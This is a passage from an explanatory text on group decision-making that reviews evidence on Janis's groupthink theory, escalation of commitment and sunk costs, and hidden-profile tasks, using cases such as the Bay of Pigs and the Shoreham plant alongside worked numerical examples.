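| Symptoms of groupthink | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalisations for ignoring warnings; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |
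| Defective decision-making | Too few alternatives; too few objectives; no second look at the preferred option; no second look at rejected options; poor search for information; bias in using it; no contingency plans |
| Outcome | Low probability of success |

In this model, cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Janis believed that a group with clear roles and good procedures could probably decide better than any of its members alone.

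In a 1989 book, he also insisted that an analyst should diagnose groupthink only if they found "practically all the symptoms", together with the antecedents and the defects in decision-making.

This requirement makes a large difference. Suppose that each of the eight symptoms appears in half of all ordinary committees, independently of the others. About 86% of these committees will then show at least three symptoms, but fewer than 4% will show at least seven. Real symptoms are unlikely to be independent, but some are certainly common. Aldag and Fuller point out that many groups believe their decision is right and press for consensus, and that this can be beneficial.

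### The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

Janis's best-known case is the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Under President Eisenhower, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had begun planning to remove Fidel Castro, and it sought John F. Kennedy's approval soon after he took office, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and quickly got into trouble, but Kennedy refused to send American forces to help because he feared a wider conflict with the Soviet Union. The Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* puts the number of men facing death or capture at about 1,400.

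Janis asked why able advisers had accepted such a weak plan. They wrongly assumed that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, and that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army. Janis found that none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about their assessment of Castro's forces.

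At least one of Kennedy's advisers, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had serious doubts. He objected to the plan in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions at the meetings, which Janis took as self-censorship. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that he should not push the matter further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. Janis called both Robert Kennedy and Rusk mindguards.

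The president asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately instead of asking whether others shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked members to vote for or against the plan but did not call on Schlesinger.

Janis contrasted this with the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, which he considered a model of good decision-making. Kennedy and several of the same advisers carefully compared possible responses to the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and chose a naval blockade. The crisis ended without war.

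The second case is less clear than he thought. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley divided it into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that the United States needed a tough military response, then carefully considered what form it should take. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as a sound process.

Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that Kennedy's committee wrongly saw the missiles as part of a Soviet plan against West Berlin, when Moscow was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She also argues that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser because he wanted a peaceful solution without a blockade. If she is right, Janis's best example of a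 healthy group shared a false assumption and punished a dissenter, but the outcome was still far better than at the Bay of Pigs.

### Learning from known failures

Janis began with disasters and looked for what had gone wrong in the meetings before them. This is a good way to find possible causes but a poor way to test them. Suppose that 20 out of 100 committee decisions turn out badly, and that members censored themselves in 12 of those 20 and in 48 of the 80 that turned out well. The rate is 60% in both groups, so self-censorship is unrelated to failure. Someone who studied only the failures would see just the 12 cases out of 20 and might blame self-censorship. Janis did include two successes, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan (the American programme of aid to post-war Europe), but he chose them knowing how they had ended.

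Hindsight is another problem. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn a decision had a bad outcome infer that the process was bad too. One of Janis's examples shows how this could happen. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel learned that his intelligence staff had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, and he joked that they might be sailing around Hawaii without anyone knowing. Janis treats the joke as a sign of an illusion of invulnerability, but hardly anyone would remember it if the carriers had been somewhere else.

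Analysts also have to decide who belonged to the group. Bertram Raven studied 12 people around President Nixon during the Watergate scandal and found that many of them disliked one another. They were loyal to Nixon and badly wanted to belong, but were not a close-knit team. Janis replied that the real decision-making group had only five members, who were on good terms when they made the crucial decisions. Both descriptions may be accurate, but analysts who can redefine the group after the event can easily protect the theory from contrary evidence.

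In 1998, Roderick Kramer used declassified documents to re-examine the Bay of Pigs decision and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He thought that Janis had made too much of group dynamics and too little of the presidents' fear of political losses. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, summarises Kramer's result as evidence of political influences but not necessarily of groupthink. Laykó (2017) reports that in March 1961 the CIA had to produce alternatives to its original Bay of Pigs plan because of political considerations.

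If the advisers had talked themselves into believing that the invasion was safe, more open discussion might have stopped it. But a president who expects to look weak if he cancels an operation has a personal reason to accept worse odds, because cancelling one that would have succeeded hurts him more than it hurts the country. He might go ahead even if his advisers described the danger accurately.

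### Coding the cases systematically

Some researchers have tried to make case studies more rigorous by counting the evidence for and against groupthink. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official report on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. They found twice as many statements indicating the presence of an element of groupthink as indicating its absence, and the ratio rose during the 24 hours before launch.

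This still lacks a comparison with successful launches, as Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged. Aldag and Fuller add that the rising ratio may only reflect people converging on a decision, as most groups do when a deadline approaches.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues made the most thorough attempt in 1992. They had readers assess ten government decisions with a Q-sort, in which a reader arranges a fixed set of descriptions from the least to the most typical of a case. The readers based each sort on a particular book or article about the decision. Tetlock and colleagues then compared the results with the patterns they would expect from groupthink and from careful, or "vigilant", decision-making.

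Their results agreed with Janis about all seven of his main cases. They also classified the British government's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. But two American military rescue attempts, of the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and of the hostages in Iran in 1980, did not fit the groupthink pattern. The policymakers had been fairly vigilant, but the outcomes were still disappointing. This suggests that hindsight did not fully determine the coding, although everyone who wrote the books and articles knew what had happened.

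Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly the stages of the model were linked. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to defective decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. Ten cases are not many for estimating this many links, but the finding about cohesion is awkward for Janis because he considered cohesion the most important antecedent.

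McCauley found a related difficulty in 1989 when he reviewed Janis's original cases, counting the missile crisis as two decisions. All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither condition could explain why six fell into groupthink and two did not. He then checked each case for six other antecedents. In the groupthink cases, 21 of a possible 36 were present, or 58%, compared with 5 of 12, or 42%, in the other two. Watergate had all six, and without it the figure for the groupthink cases drops to 15 of 30, or 50%. The antecedents that best separated the two kinds of case were isolation, a leader who promoted a particular solution, and members with similar backgrounds.

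Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) studied 19 international crises that American presidents had faced, rather than only disasters. Crises with more defects in decision-making tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and more international conflict. This supports the last link in Janis's chain, from defective decision-making to bad outcomes, but it does not show that cohesion caused the defects, since haste, poor organisation or an overbearing leader could also produce them.

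Esser counted ten examples of groupthink and five of vigilant decision-making that case studies had confirmed by 1998. Many of these classifications come from narrative accounts that did not apply Janis's own rule that nearly every symptom must be found.

### Experiments on cohesion

Experimenters can avoid hindsight by deciding in advance which groups will be cohesive. In 1977, Matie Flowers gave 40 groups of four a case about a school in crisis, whose problems included money, ageing teachers and a possible strike. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. She also trained some leaders to encourage discussion and others to press for their own solution. The leader's style affected how many solutions the groups proposed and how many facts they used, but friends and strangers did not differ on either measure.

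In *Groupthink* (1984), Michael Callaway and James Esser tested cohesion and procedure together. They told some of their 32 groups that the members were compatible and told others that the members were not. They instructed half of the groups to consider all the alternatives fully. One task was to rank items by how useful they would be after a shipwreck, so the experimenters could compare each group's ranking with an expert's.

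Neither cohesion nor the instructions affected the quality of the decisions. Callaway and Esser then regrouped the data by how cohesive the members said their groups were. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, and highly cohesive groups without the instructions tended to make the worst. The latter also showed little disagreement and a lot of confidence. Janis would have predicted this pattern, but it appeared only after the first analysis had found no effect. The discussion may also have influenced members' ratings of cohesion, because a group that agrees quickly may feel close for that reason.

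Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and two colleagues reported the strongest experimental evidence for the theory in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). In their first experiment, 180 students in groups of three worked on a problem about a car-parts assembly line where one ageing worker was slowing everyone down. The best solutions, such as rotating the workers every hour, scored 7 points, and solutions that contradicted the facts of the case scored 1.

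Groups in the high-cohesion condition received a group name and name tags, and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, the experimenters set up a video camera and told some groups that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training classes. The table gives the average quality of the solutions.

| | Low threat | High threat |
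|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did poorly, as Janis expected. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, although on his account they should have been the least prone to groupthink. Cohesion seemed to help when there was no threat and to hurt when there was one. Averaged over both levels of threat, cohesive groups scored 2.90 and non-cohesive groups 3.10, a very small difference.

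Members of cohesive groups rated their solutions as less risky than members of other groups did (2.20 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale). This fits Janis's idea that close-knit groups underestimate danger. But the experiment did not measure a choice shift, because it compared groups with each other and not with what their members would have chosen alone. Members of cohesive groups also said they felt more comfortable raising objections, which does not fit the usual picture of groupthink.

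Students who wore the name tags did not describe their groups as more cohesive, which raises some doubt about whether the tags worked, although a second experiment confirmed that the procedure had the intended effect. In a third experiment, cohesive groups under threat made better decisions if they had an excuse for doing badly. Turner and colleagues concluded that members of these groups had been trying to protect the group's good image and could think more clearly when failure would not reflect badly on the group.

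The broadest test came from Won-Woo Park in 2000. He put 256 students into 64 groups of four for a 50-minute role-playing exercise and measured all 24 variables in the model. Only two of his 23 predictions received statistically significant support, according to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. If none of the predicted relationships existed, about one of the 23 tests should reach significance at the 5% level by chance. So Park seems to have found real relationships, but most of them contradict the model.

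In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies of cohesion and decision quality and found no overall relationship. The data suggested that cohesion might harm decisions when it came from members liking one another, rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group, and when the group was large. In a 1993 experiment, Bernthal and Insko similarly linked groupthink to social and emotional bonds but not to a shared commitment to the task. An organisation therefore has little reason to avoid appointing people who care about the work, but it might be more careful about appointing a large committee of friends.

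Research on company teams gives further reason to separate these kinds of cohesion. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) reports a survey of 108 employees in 30 teams about a recent crisis. Janis's model treats its eight symptoms as a set, but six of them divided into two clusters in this survey. Pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship correlated with defective decision-making (0.44). The illusion of invulnerability, the illusion of unanimity and belief in the group's morality correlated with better reported performance (0.47).

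Memory may partly explain the second correlation. A team that has just survived a crisis has good reason to remember itself as united and confident. Choi and Kim reduced this problem by having some team members rate the symptoms and others rate performance, but everyone already knew how the crisis had ended. The measure of the second cluster was also unreliable, and Choi and Kim called their results tentative.

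### Is the theory wrong, or only badly tested?

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies since the theory appeared, about one a year. They found that researchers had rarely observed the full pattern of effects, that few experiments had produced the bad decisions the theory is supposed to explain, and that nobody had confirmed the whole causal chain.

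Part of the difficulty is that the theory can be read in several ways. On a strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the antecedent conditions are present. On an additive reading, it gets worse with each one. Turner and Pratkanis knew of no published evidence for either. They thought the results better fitted a looser reading, in which the effects depend on which conditions occur together. This reading fits the crossed pattern in the assembly-line experiment, but it would also fit almost any other pattern unless someone specified the combinations in advance.

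Aldag (2022) is much harsher. He calls groupthink a monument to "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for claims that feel true whatever the evidence. Some people use "groupthink" only for excessive agreement-seeking, which psychologists had studied long before Janis. Others use it for any group process that comes before a bad decision, which makes every bad group decision groupthink by definition. Aldag does not object to the everyday use of the word as long as people understand that evidence of conformity does not validate the rest of Janis's model.

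Defenders have answered in two ways. The first is to broaden the theory. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis thought. This would explain why researchers find some symptoms in groups that are neither close-knit nor in a crisis. But Janis used cohesion and stress to explain why some groups fail and others do not, so broadening the theory gives up much of what made it distinctive. If most groups show the symptoms, the theory no longer identifies which committees to worry about.

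The other answer is that experiments have never created real cohesion. Giving people name tags or falsely telling them they are compatible may not produce anything like the loyalty of a president's advisers. Turner and colleagues made a similar criticism of the earlier experiments, whose members may not even have thought of themselves as a group. Students who rank survival equipment also face no consequences if they are wrong, and Park acknowledged that his groups' decisions had no real consequences either.

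This is a fair objection, but it does not explain all the results, because some of the groups studied had a shared history, though not a president's responsibilities. In Carrie Leana's study, students who had worked together for 15 weeks censored themselves less than strangers did. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari studied business students who had spent about three months in competing teams. The more cohesive teams reported less self-censorship and discussed more alternatives.

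Janis's own article contains a better defence. He accepted that people who feel secure in a group are less afraid to speak up, but he worried that they might come to share the group's assumptions so fully that no objection occurred to them. Such people would truthfully report that they had censored nothing, so the finding that friends feel freer to disagree is weaker evidence against him than it seems. But it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether a group has no doubts because it has suppressed them or because the plan is good. To test his claim, an experimenter would need to plant a flaw in the plan and see whether cohesive groups were less likely to find it.

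### Leadership and procedure

The effect of directive leaders is easier to find. In Flowers's experiment, groups whose leader pressed for a particular solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Fodor and Smith (1982) reported similar results for leaders with a strong need for power. In *Testing the groupthink model* (2001), Ahlfinger and Esser found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Members' inclination to conform made no difference, which suggests that changing how the leader runs the meeting may be more useful than choosing independent-minded members.

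Aldag and Fuller object that some of this is true almost by definition. A leader told to push one solution and cut off discussion will naturally hear fewer alternatives. Flowers also did not measure the quality of the decisions, and Turner and Pratkanis note that the early experiments on leadership style found no harm to performance. It seems safe to say that a directive leader narrows the discussion, but not that this usually leads to a worse decision.

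In Leana's experiment, groups whose directive leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, although members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. This suggests that a leader can move a group's decision without changing every member's mind. In the five-member committee whose members required chances of 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9 in ten, a domineering chair who wrote 3 could pull the decision 2.8 points from the mean towards risk, and one who wrote 9 could pull it 3.2 points towards caution. Janis studied leaders who favoured bold action, so his cases make groupthink look like a cause of risk-taking, but deference to a cautious leader could make a group refuse something safe.

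There is less evidence about procedure, but most of it fits what Janis expected. In 1978, John Courtright found that supposedly compatible groups expressed the least disagreement when the experimenters told them to cooperate and limit their discussion, although their solutions were no worse. In a 1985 experiment, Callaway, Marriott and Esser found that better procedures made groups take longer but did not improve their decisions.

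The jury in the 1984 drug trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean had most of the antecedents of groupthink, but Christopher Neck and Moorhead found none of the symptoms. They credited the jury's methodical way of working. This one case can't prove them right, because the jurors also had no leader promoting a particular verdict, which could have protected them instead.

Janis's remedies follow the same logic. He advised leaders to hold back their opinions at first, invite outside experts to challenge the group, and hold a second meeting before making a decision final. He also recommended appointing members as devil's advocates to argue against the proposal.

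Making members answerable for the decision may help too. Marceline Kroon, Paul 't Hart and Dik van Kreveld (1991) had groups play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Groups that expected to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made less risky choices than groups that did not. This fits the older idea that people take more risk when they can spread the blame. But a follow-up experiment found similar effects on the discussion only in groups of men. Kroon and colleagues expected accountability to work mainly when a group is afraid of failing, and did not expect it to restrain a group excited by the prospect of great success.

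## Escalation of commitment: how money already spent affects a group's decision to continue

Members who approved a project have an extra reason to keep it going, because stopping would mean admitting they were wrong. They may also feel that stopping would waste what the group has already spent on it. Either motive can make a committee accept a risk it would refuse if the project were new.

### The sunk-cost error

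A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that cannot be recovered. Suppose a project has cost 90 and needs 10 more to earn 5. Finishing it would lose 95 in total and stopping now would lose 90, so the project should stop. The same would be true if it had cost 9 or 900 so far. According to Heath (1995), a good decision weighs future costs against future benefits and ignores past ones.

The rule can also favour continuing with a project that nobody should have started. If the last 10 would earn 15, the group should spend it, even though the project will still lose 85 overall. In 2009 an investigating committee found that Amsterdam's city council should never have approved the North–South metro line, whose expected cost had more than doubled. The city carried on building, according to *Early termination of failing projects*. That decision could still have been right, because it depended on the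 remaining cost and the value of a finished line.

A committee that counts money already spent will approve a product at a lower chance of safety than it should. Suppose a false approval would cause a loss of 90 and a false rejection a loss of 10, so the committee should require a 90% chance that the product is safe. If the developer has spent 20 on the product and members think a refusal would waste it, they will treat the loss from a false rejection as 30. They will then approve at 90/(90 + 30), or 75%, and accept a 25% chance of harm instead of 10%. The committee should count the benefits that people would lose through a refusal, but not the 20 already spent. Likewise, it should not count the training bill when it reviews an expensive AI model just before release.

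### Staw's experiment and its replications

Research on escalation began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of the company's two divisions should receive $10 million, while the others were told that a different officer had made this choice. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

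Students gave the chosen division more money if they had picked it themselves. They also gave it more if it had done badly than if it had done well. Both effects were medium-sized, at about half a standard deviation. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it the most. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision.

Recent attempts to replicate this result have been less successful. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people, using the same or very similar materials, in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. The table shows how much of the $20 million people put, on average, into the division chosen first.

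| | They chose it themselves | Another officer chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The division had done well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| The division had done badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Dhanda and colleagues describe this as partial support. People gave a division more money if they had chosen it themselves, but they gave less to a failing division than to a successful one, the opposite of what Staw found. Even those responsible for a failing choice gave most of the new money to the other division. Responsibility also made a larger difference after success ($2.47 million) than after failure ($1.42 million). If people were mainly trying to justify a mistake, the difference should have been larger after failure.

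In a 2021 study in *Economics and Business Review*, Michał Białek and two colleagues found no escalation among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the more promising division. Unlike Staw, they did not ask participants to write down reasons for their first choice, a step that might strengthen attachment to it. They also list earlier replications with mixed results, including one in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not.

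A simpler explanation may be that people like the projects they choose. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people responsible for a choice favoured it more strongly, and that responsibility had no further effect on reinvestment once the analysis controlled for this preference. People who had not made the choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

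### Ski trips, theatre tickets and an obsolete plane

Money already spent may matter even to people with no past decision to defend. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor started selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would spend the remaining money to finish the plane. Only 10 of 60 other students (17%) would spend the company's last $1 million on the same idea when it had not yet invested anything in it.

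Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the chance that the plane would succeed financially. Those who had already invested put it at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who had not. Past spending can therefore affect a committee's estimate of success, and members who believe they are ignoring sunk costs may still be too optimistic.

The effect also occurs when someone else spent the money. When the story described another company instead of the student's own, 64% still wanted to finish the plane. Arkes and Blumer think that people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. Training in economics didn't seem to reduce the effect. In another question, students had to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, one that cost $100 and one that cost $50 but promised to be more enjoyable. Economics students who had studied sunk costs that term chose the $100 trip about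 as often (33%) as psychology students who had never taken economics (36%).

However, the ski trips are weaker evidence than they appear. In the original version, 54% of students chose the expensive trip, but 51% also chose it when the trips were free prizes. Students who paid nothing cannot have been trying to get their money's worth, so some may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

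Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of real spending by selling theatre season tickets at three randomly assigned prices. Over the first five plays, people who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those given a $2 discount and 3.29 for those given a $7 discount. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The sample had only 54 people, and the early difference was significant only in a one-tailed test.

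More recent experiments with real stakes have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) let people earn a lottery ticket by working and then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket, and about a third of this effect came from people's general reluctance to part with things they own. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found the usual sunk-cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions, but the reverse when the same people made choices in a behavioural task.

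A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending more money or time. It sorted the possible causes into the project itself, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. But projects that have cost a lot are often close to completion, as the imaginary plane was. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993, closeness to completion affected decisions, while the amount spent had little effect. Someone who wants to finish a plane because it is nearly ready may be making a different mistake from someone who wants to recover the money already spent, or may not be making a mistake at all if little work remains.

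### Do groups escalate more than individuals?

Groups, like individuals, seem to escalate their commitment to earlier investments. Diffusion of responsibility, which Wallach, Kogan and Bem used to explain risky shifts, predicts that groups should escalate less, because a member who shares the blame for a bad decision has less to justify. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, studied 183 people who made investment decisions alone or together, and found escalation in both cases. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* also reports that groups escalated when they were responsible for the earlier investment.

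Glen Whyte (1993) compared individuals and groups on six scenarios and found that groups escalated more often and more severely. He thought people escalate to avoid a certain loss, and doubted that they do it mainly to justify themselves. Stopping makes the loss final, while continuing offers some chance of escaping it. The same preference makes people gamble when a choice is worded in terms of deaths instead of lives saved.

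Seibert and Goltz (2001), in *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups*, gave individuals and groups of three a modified version of Staw's case with a series of decisions. Groups put more money into the failing course than individuals did, but only after repeated decisions. Donald Hantula said in an interview with the consultancy Aubrey Daniels that he and his colleagues also found that escalation persisted more in groups of business students than in individuals. This was true whether or not the group members had worked together before, which again gives little support to Janis's emphasis on cohesion.

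Polarization could amplify a shared wish to continue, and so could majority voting alone. Suppose five students from the radar-plane experiment voted independently. If money had already been spent, each would have an 85% chance of voting to continue, and the chance of a majority doing so would be 98%. If no money had been spent, the individual chance would be 17% and the majority chance 4%. The effect of past spending would grow from 69 percentage points among individuals to 94 among groups, without anyone becoming more attached to the project.

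Smith, Tindale and Steiner found in *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* that majorities that made the sunk-cost error tended to prevail over minorities that reasoned better. In many problems, one person with the right answer can convince the others. That is harder with sunk costs because "we can't waste what we've spent" sounds sensible to most people, and a dissenter has to persuade them that past spending is irrelevant.

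The same mechanism should make groups better than individuals when most members start out willing to stop. If each of five people had a 23% chance of keeping the inferior lottery ticket, as in the experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, a majority would keep it only 8% of the time. This may be one reason the results differ, because groups will escalate more than individuals when the scenario tempts most people to continue. It does not easily explain why Seibert and Goltz saw a difference only after several rounds, since voting should amplify a majority from the start. Perhaps individuals become discouraged sooner than groups do. McCain (1986) found that business students first escalated and then withdrew as the failures continued, and members of a group may talk one another out of withdrawing.

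### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The best-known organisational case is the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, which Jerry Ross and Barry Staw analysed in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 and expected it to cost about $75 million. When the company abandoned it in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion and the plant had never supplied power commercially.

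The company's managers approved a cheap nuclear plant, then a larger one, and then kept paying as construction fell behind, so they never decided at a single meeting to spend $5 billion. Federal regulators allowed construction to begin in 1973, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island they required better plans for evacuating the surrounding area. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning. The company still finished the plant and obtained permission to test it at low power. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant over to New York State for closure, in a settlement that let it recover much of the cost from its customers.

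Ross and Staw argue that the reasons for continuing changed. At first the plant looked profitable. Later the managers also had to defend their own judgment and maintain a public position, and eventually the company's survival seemed to depend on the plant. A board that meets once a year to approve the next instalment might not notice such a change.

A series of approvals can lead to a large loss even if each one weighs only future costs and benefits. Suppose a finished plant would be worth 100, and a board approves it at an estimated cost of 80. After spending 60, the board learns that the plant needs another 70, and it continues because 70 is less than 100. After it spends 50 more, the estimate of the remaining cost is 60, so it continues again. If that estimate is right, the board will have spent 170 on a plant worth 100.

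The board's mistake is to keep trusting the estimates. The last 50 spent reduced the remaining cost by only 10, and at that rate finishing the plant would take another 300. Past spending cannot justify continuing, but it is evidence of how accurate the forecasts are, so the board should not ignore it completely.

### Good reasons to continue

A group can be right to continue after bad news, for example because cancelling would cost more than finishing. Suppose the group would owe contractors 7 for cancelling the project that needs 10 more to earn 5. Finishing would lose 5 and stopping would lose 7, so the group should finish.

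Continuing can also be worthwhile because it reveals whether the project will work. Suppose a test costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the group can spend another 20 to get something worth 80. If it fails, the group stops. The expected gain is 0.2 × (80 − 20) − 10 = 2, so the test is worth running even though the project will probably fail. Economists call this *option value*. But if the group would spend the extra 20 even after a failed test, the plan has an expected loss of 30 − 0.2 × 80 = 14. Before approving another stage, a committee should therefore ask whether it would be able to refuse the one after it.

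Reputation is a more ambiguous reason to continue. In three experiments with 3,888 people, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had continued with a failing course of action than to those who had backed out, and the decision-makers who had continued later returned 15% more. An organisation that abandons projects easily may find it hard to attract partners. However, managers can protect their own reputations in ways that harm the organisation, as Kramer suspected the presidents in Janis's cases of doing. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* argues that escalation is not irrational in itself, so an observer needs to know why people continued before blaming sunk costs.

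### Separating the people who start a project from those who review it

If people escalate to defend their own decisions, somebody else should decide whether to continue, as Staw and Ross recommended in 1987. They also recommended reassuring managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience.

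The employees imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 pursuing a sale that would probably go to a competitor. They could stop, or risk another $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing had an expected loss of $80,000, compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping. Half read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that their predecessor had. The next table shows how many chose to continue.

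| Who authorised the spending | The feedback said the judgment had been poor | The feedback said the judgment had been good |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 9 of 29 (31%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| A predecessor | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

On average, replacing the decision-maker made little difference: 50% of those responsible continued, compared with 45% of the newcomers. Reassuring responsible employees about their judgment made them more willing to continue. Those told it had been good would continue with a 29% chance of success, while those told it had been poor required 49%.

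Barton and colleagues suggest that an organisation might do better to keep the original managers and describe disappointing results in harsh terms. Adopting that policy on the basis of this experiment would be risky. Everyone in the experiment received accurate information, but in a real organisation people who expect blame may hide the bad news that reviewers need in order to stop a failing project. The employees also only imagined having made the first decision, and the two kinds of feedback came with differently worded options.

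A newcomer may not be independent. If preference drives escalation, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, a new reviewer who already likes the project offers little protection. *Vicarious Entrapment* raises the possibility that personal ties also matter when decision-makers feel connected to their predecessors. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more when a partner had put in effort, and also when they thought the partner could see their decisions. In 2022, Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt retested the effect of changing who is responsible, and *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, classes the result as mixed.

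### Accountability and stopping rules

Another proposal is to judge people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. People whose careers depend on the result may continue a failing project in the hope that it recovers. Having to explain their reasoning gives them a motive to consider the case for stopping. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several techniques and reported that this kind of accountability reduced escalation, as did making failure less threatening and setting minimum targets in advance.

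The result on accountability has not held up well. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but did not find the original effects. A second experiment used a stronger form of accountability, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed. The benefit of making failure less threatening is also hard to reconcile with what happened when Barton and colleagues reassured their employees.

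The case for fixing stopping criteria in advance is clearer. Members choose them before they have spent much or become strongly attached to the project, and the criteria make bad news harder to explain away. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people repeatedly allocate money to marketing a software product, after giving them either clear or ambiguous feedback. When the results turned bad, only those who had received ambiguous feedback escalated. McCain found that people also escalated less when other investments were available, so a review could require members to compare the project with the best alternative use of the money.

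A badly chosen criterion can make a group stop too early. Heath argued that people set mental budgets for their projects and sometimes quit when the budget runs out, even if finishing would earn more than the remaining cost. A group with a budget of 95 would abandon a project that had cost 90 and needed 10 more to earn 50. A rule tied to evidence, such as stopping if a prototype has not passed a particular test by June, avoids this problem, although the members still have to follow it.

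## Missing information, dissent and the procedures meant to bring them out

A stopping rule tied to evidence helps only if the committee hears the evidence. A member may know the decisive fact and never mention it, even if nobody is pressing for agreement or has an earlier decision to defend.

### Facts that members keep to themselves

A *hidden profile* is a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Suppose three people must decide whether a drug is safe enough to approve. They come to the meeting with this information.

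| Member | Reassuring facts that everyone knows | Worrying fact that only this member knows |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Nobody died in the main trial; side effects were mild | A similar drug caused strokes |
| Liver specialist | The same two facts | Some patients had abnormal liver tests |
| Statistician | The same two facts | The trial left out the sickest patients |

Suppose also that the odds of safety start out even, that each reassuring fact doubles them and that each worrying fact halves them. Each member then puts the odds at 2 to 1, a 67% chance that the drug is safe. All five facts together give odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. If approval requires 60%, all three members would vote without discussion to approve a drug that should be rejected on the combined facts. Treating their opinions as independent would count the two reassuring facts three times and raise the odds to 8 to 1.

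If all the members knew the worrying facts but only individual members knew the reassuring ones, the same silence could lead them to refuse a safe drug. Failing to pool facts therefore pushes a committee towards whatever its shared briefing favours, which is probably approval if the applicant wrote the briefing.

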